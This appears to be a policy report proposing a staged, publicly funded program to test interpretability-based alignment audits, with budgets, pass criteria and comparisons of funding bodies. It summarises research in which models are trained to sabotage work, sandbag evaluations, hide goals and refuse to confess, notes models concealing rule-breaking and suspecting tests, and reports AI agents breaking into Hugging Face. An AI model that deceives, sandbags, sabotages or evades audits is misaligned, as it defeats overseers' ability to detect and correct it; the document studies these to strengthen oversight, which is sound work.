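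Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and already runs the Alignment Project, so it knows many of the researchers whose methods a program would test. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, later giving it its current name. But it is part of a ministry, so a future minister could redirect it without a vote in Parliament. It also depends on the labs' goodwill for early access to their models, which could make it reluctant to announce that a trial at one of the labs had failed.

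ARIA has better legal protection, because the 2022 Act that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, although they still influence its budget. It also showed that it can cancel its own work when it dropped its £18 million competition. But that decision rested on the judgement of a few people, and a less careful director could use the same freedom to abandon a sound trial.

The labs could run a program themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. A consortium of labs would know better than any outsider whether a method could fit into a production training run, but its members would have little reason to choose methods that cost them money or to publish a result that might lead to regulation.

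To get around a similar problem in energy, Richard Lester and David Hart proposed that boards of electric utilities choose regional demonstrations from projects that a federal agency had approved, and then oversee them, according to ITIF. ITIF feared that the utilities would be too cautious. AI labs might be cautious in a different way, preferring methods that also improve their products. An outside body would therefore have to choose which methods to test, and the labs would advise on how to test them.

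A philanthropic fund can act quickly and does not depend on elections, but some of its money may depend on the labs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers all causes and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient already pays for some scrutiny of the labs. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

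A fund that keeps 60 percent of its money in lab shares shrinks by 30 percent if those shares lose half their value. A serious AI accident could cause such a fall just when the trials are most needed. Donors who still own the shares might also hesitate to pay for a trial that could embarrass the lab. They could avoid much of this by selling enough shares at the start to pay for the whole program and putting the cash in a separate trust.

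In Britain, the best arrangement would probably be for ARIA to hold the money and decide when to stop the trials, while the AI Security Institute tests the methods. Neither would then be evaluating its own work, and a minister who weakened the institute would not automatically end the trials. The United States has no close equivalent to ARIA for this purpose. An American program would do better to give a single appropriation to an independent trustee and pay CAISI for the tests, with a second evaluator under contract in case CAISI lost its staff.

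## An alignment demonstration program worked through

Suppose ARIA, or a trustee in the United States, has the money to try one method and picks an interpretability-based audit of every new model before release. The auditors would talk to the model and examine its internal activity, looking for goals or habits the lab did not intend. Taking such audits from an open-weight model to unsubsidized use at a second lab might cost about $31 million, of which the public would pay about $13 million. It would be harder to show that the audits work. When researchers tested auditors by planting flaws in models, the auditors classified every model correctly in one experiment and did worse than chance in another.

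### What auditors find

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In an early game at Anthropic in 2025, the model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score well in training, and to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the flaw. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Outside auditors seldom had such access. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025) noted that they could still generally only send prompts to an unreleased model and read its answers.

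*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's release audit. Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over so many conversations obscured the evidence. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing. Five models is also a small sample. Guessing would classify all five correctly about 3 percent of the time, and an auditor who is only 55 percent accurate would do so about 5 percent of the time.

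*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit FAR.AI. Two of the five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the auditors. A team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one model correctly, wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it worked better as a remedy than as a way to detect sandbagging.

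In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt. Using conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Interpretability tools, by contrast, helped with the easier models but often made the results worse on the harder ones. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

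A newer interpretability tool may do better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description captured more of the activity. An agent with this tool could uncover a flawed Claude model's hidden motive without seeing any training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent without the tool, according to Anthropic figures reported in MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*. That is a large improvement, but the agent still failed in most attempts. The descriptions also contain many false statements, so auditors have to check them by other means.

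### Planted flaws and real ones

These results depend heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's ordinary training than when they added it afterwards. A team that tests its audit on only one kind of flawed model could therefore overestimate how well the audit works.

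The error can also go the other way. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that crude training can damage a model's general abilities, and that one common interpretability tool worked worse on the damaged models. They recommend checking that a flawed model still converses and reasons like the original. Even when the flawed models are well made, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted flaws will help with natural ones.

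At least one natural case is encouraging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw from the tool's descriptions that the model was fixated on the user being a non-native English speaker. They then found faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. However, the symptom was already visible, and a release audit also has to find flaws that nobody has noticed.

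### Five stages and a budget

No lab has published what an audit costs, so these figures are estimates. They assume that an outside researcher costs $500,000 a year including overheads, a lab engineer costs $1 million, and an hour on one advanced chip costs $3. A million chip-hours is about a thousand chips running for six weeks. The size of the outside team is based on Apollo Research, which has six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

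| Stage | Length | Work | Public pays | Labs pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replication on an open-weight model | 4 months | Six outside researchers; 100,000 chip-hours | $1.3 million | Nothing |
| 2. Trial on a lab's older model | 4 months | Six outside researchers, three lab engineers; 300,000 chip-hours | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 3. Parallel run on current models | 6 months | Six outside researchers, four lab engineers; 1 million chip-hours | $4.5 million | $2.0 million |
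| 4. Routine use at one lab | 12 months | Audits of four releases at $3 million each; three outside researchers | $4.5 million | $9.0 million |
| 5. Unsubsidized use at a second lab | 6 months | Audits of two releases at $3 million each; three outside researchers | $0.75 million | $6.0 million |
| Total | 32 months | | $12.95 million | $18.0 million |

In the second and third stages, the public pays for the outside team and the computing, while the lab contributes its engineers and access to the model. In the fourth stage, the public pays half the cost of the first two audits and nothing for the last two. The public also pays for independent checks in the last two stages.

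The cost of computing for the third stage is the least certain figure, because the newest tool requires training two networks of roughly the model's size for every model it examines. If the stage took ten times as much computing as assumed, the bill would be $30 million instead of $3 million, more than twice the public budget for all five stages. The contract would therefore need a dollar limit on computing.

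Funding in stages works well when a program starts with several methods, because it can stop paying for those that fail. If a program began with eight methods and half of those remaining failed at the end of each of the first three stages, the public would spend $31.5 million to bring one method through a year of routine use. Paying for all eight to go that far would cost $97.6 million.

The thresholds in the next table are also judgements. The 60 percent target is slightly above the best tool's average in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues.

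| Stage | Test to pass | What the program publishes | What ends the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors find the flaw in at least 60 percent of 40 flawed models, wrongly accuse at most 10 percent of 40 clean ones, and beat conversation alone by 15 points | Everything, including the models | Conversation alone does about as well |
| 2 | The same success rates on a smaller set of models, without access to training data | The method, the results and the percentage increase in computing | The success rate falls below 40 percent, or the lab withholds access |
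| 3 | Auditors find new planted flaws in two current models and file their other findings before release | Results within 90 days, with a list of what the lab removed | The audit misses most planted flaws, or cannot finish in time to be useful |
| 4 | The lab acts on the findings and pays in full for the last two audits | A short report on each release | The lab stops when the subsidy does |
| 5 | A second lab audits two releases and passes a fresh test with planted flaws | The second lab's results and relative costs | No second lab agrees within a year |

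The comparison with conversation alone matters most in the first stage. If auditors do as well by only talking to the model as they do with interpretability tools, the program should fund the cheaper method and drop the tools. The flawed models should come from several training methods, with a minimum score for each, so that high scores on easy cases can't hide failures on hard ones. Even with 40 flawed models, a measured success rate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Taylor and colleagues required auditors to state how confident they were and to give evidence that a referee could follow, which would keep a team from passing by lucky guesses.

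The second stage uses an older model because a trial on it cannot delay a product. The lab's engineers would train the flaws into it, so the outside team would never need to take a copy of the model out of the lab.

In the third stage, the audit runs alongside the lab's normal checks, and the lab decides on the release without seeing the audit's findings. Auditors could seal these findings and compare them a few months later with the problems users reported. But if the auditors think a model may cause serious harm, they must tell the lab at once, even though this spoils part of the experiment.

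An audit just before public release may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The third stage should therefore include a check before the lab's own staff start using the model. This check might be hard to do quickly, because training a new interpretability tool could take much longer than Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview. The auditors could prepare the tool on an earlier version of the model, then test whether it still works on the finished one.

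The contract should also settle who controls publication. METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. If a demonstration program gave a company that power, it could not guarantee that failures would be published.

### Contracts that outlast a model

The Energy Department took up to a year to negotiate its carbon capture agreements, which is a long time at a frontier lab. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review, mentions Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as recent predecessors, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* covers the successor released about three months later. If a lab released a new model every three months, it would release ten during the 32-month plan.

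An agreement should therefore identify the model by its role, such as "the lab's most capable model in internal use", and let the parties add each new model with a short order. AI companies can move faster than the energy negotiations did. By Mowshowitz's dates, OpenAI signed its agreements with outside evaluators about nine weeks after Sam Altman promised them access, though it may have moved this fast partly because it granted less access than promised. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends that US agencies use "other transaction" agreements, which free them from many of the usual contracting rules.

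Another difficulty is that there are so few labs. A power plant developer can hope for dozens of customers, but if two or three labs decline, the fifth stage fails even if the method is good. Kraprayoon proposes a research consortium in which companies contribute model access and computing credits, and in return share the costs, the rights and early use of the results. A program could use that arrangement to recruit the second lab at the start. That lab's engineers could help choose the tests, which would make it harder for them to dismiss the results later.

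### Measuring the audit

Alignment can't be metered the way a power plant's electricity output can. The program can partly work around this by planting flaws in some models and counting how many the auditors find. This tests the auditors, much as a laboratory checks an instrument against a known sample, but it does not show how many natural flaws a model has.

A successful demonstration could still do harm if people conclude too much from it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have a serious hidden flaw, and labs withhold every model in which auditors find one. If the auditors find 60 percent of the flaws, 40 flawed models reach the public. If they find only 22 percent, as in the hardest group that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, 78 do. Suppose also that labs trust the audit and relax their other precautions, so that each flawed model they release does 50 percent more damage. Compared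 with having no audit, total damage then falls by 40 percent if auditors find 60 percent of the flaws, but rises by 17 percent if they find only 22 percent.

More generally, let *d* be the share of flaws that auditors find and *r* the proportional increase in damage from relaxed precautions. The audit reduces harm only if

(1 − *d*) × (1 + *r*) < 1.

With *d* at 22 percent, any increase by labs must be at most 28 percent. The program could limit *r* directly by making the lab promise to keep its other safeguards throughout the fourth stage. It should also report success in narrow terms, such as "auditors found 24 of 40 planted flaws", and never say that a model passed a safety test.

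### Whether audits keep working as models grow

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and little of it compares the same method on models of different sizes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool for three Claude models. The version for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three models, scored best on four of five tests. But they trained each version with a different amount of computing and warn against treating the results as a comparison of model sizes. They also examined sixteen sets of test conversations. In ten sets, the tool picked up signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 percent of conversations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, adds that interpretability tools regularly revealed signs of concealment while that model was breaking rules, even when its written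 reasoning gave no hint. Such tools may become more valuable as models say less about what they are doing.

Ordinary tests have done worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model OpenAI paused in July failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. The model could work on a problem for much longer than earlier ones, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. An audit can therefore miss a more capable model's failures even when the model hides nothing, because nobody thought to test for them.

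*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a decline in the success rate could go unnoticed. Let *C* be the number of good outcomes, *U* the number of hidden failures and *p* the share of those failures that auditors find. The audited success rate is *C*/(*C* + *pU*), but the true rate is *C*/(*C* + *U*). Suppose a system produces 900 good outcomes and 100 failures, and auditors find half of the failures. They report a success rate of about 95 percent, but the true rate is 90 percent. If a larger system produces 900 good outcomes and 500 failures, and auditors find only one failure in ten, they again count 50 failures and report about 95 percent, although the true rate has fallen to about 64 percent. This decline is theoretical, and nobody has measured one in real models. Better detection could close the gap between the two rates.

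A pass in the third stage should therefore expire each time the lab trains a substantially more capable model. Auditors would then have to find a new set of planted flaws in that model before anyone relied on their verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of flawed model best resembles future ones, so the set should include the hardest kinds available.

### Legal requirements

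A law can take effect at every lab at once, including labs that would never volunteer for a demonstration, and the companies would pay the cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed an extreme version, in which the US government would compel leading companies to collaborate on alignment and to train their riskiest models in secure government facilities.

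Current proposals are more modest. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers to publish how they consider risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. None of this needs a demonstration first, because nobody doubts that a lab can report an incident. Legal requirements work better than demonstrations for reporting, record-keeping and access for outside evaluators, and for any method whose effects and cost are already well known.

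Interpretability audits aren't ready to be required by regulation. A lab could comply by running an audit that finds very little, and a detailed rule might force labs to keep using the tools of 2026 after better ones appear.

### Grants to independent institutes

A government could instead use the plan's $13 million of public money to employ 26 outside researchers for a year. They would not need a lab's permission to start work or publish a failure. Universities and independent groups produced much of the evidence that planted flaws can mislead. For example, Wang, Bau and Wallace work at Northeastern University, and most of Szablewski's team belonged to LASR Labs, an independent research group.

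Grants can also be quick. Kraprayoon cites an earlier scheme of small, fast research grants in which more than 10 percent of projects led to transformative results. Fist and colleagues recommend prizes for verifying how AI chips are used, arguing that prizes suit goals a funder can specify clearly. Finding planted flaws is such a goal, so a prize could work there too.

Grants are better for inventing methods, designing tests and building realistic flawed models. But Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion parameters, and more money alone would not have let them test a frontier lab's unreleased model. Grants could pay for the first stage of the plan and improve the tests used later, but they cannot replace the second and third stages.

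### Leaving adoption to the labs

Anthropic developed its newest interpretability tool, used it in the audit of Opus 4.6 and published it in May 2026. A public program that takes 14 months to complete its first three stages would have been much slower. Labs have also invited outside scrutiny without a law or a subsidy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Leaving adoption to the labs is the better policy for methods that improve the product, such as RLHF or activation probes.

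Voluntary adoption is a serious alternative for audits too. If the program chose Anthropic for the fourth stage, much of the subsidy would pay for work that Anthropic already does. The program should choose a lab that does not yet run such audits, or pay Anthropic nothing and fund only the independent tests. Under voluntary adoption, however, the lab chooses the tests and can drop them when they become slow or embarrassing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also warns that audits take a great deal of researchers' time, which gives a lab in a hurry a strong reason to cut them.

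A government could also combine these approaches and stop funding the method after the third stage, when it would have spent $7.7 million. If auditors had found most of the planted flaws in two current models, lawmakers could require other labs to run such audits or show that another method works equally well. If the auditors had failed, the government would know not to require the audits. Either way, it would save the remaining $5.25 million, and the labs would pay for any routine use.
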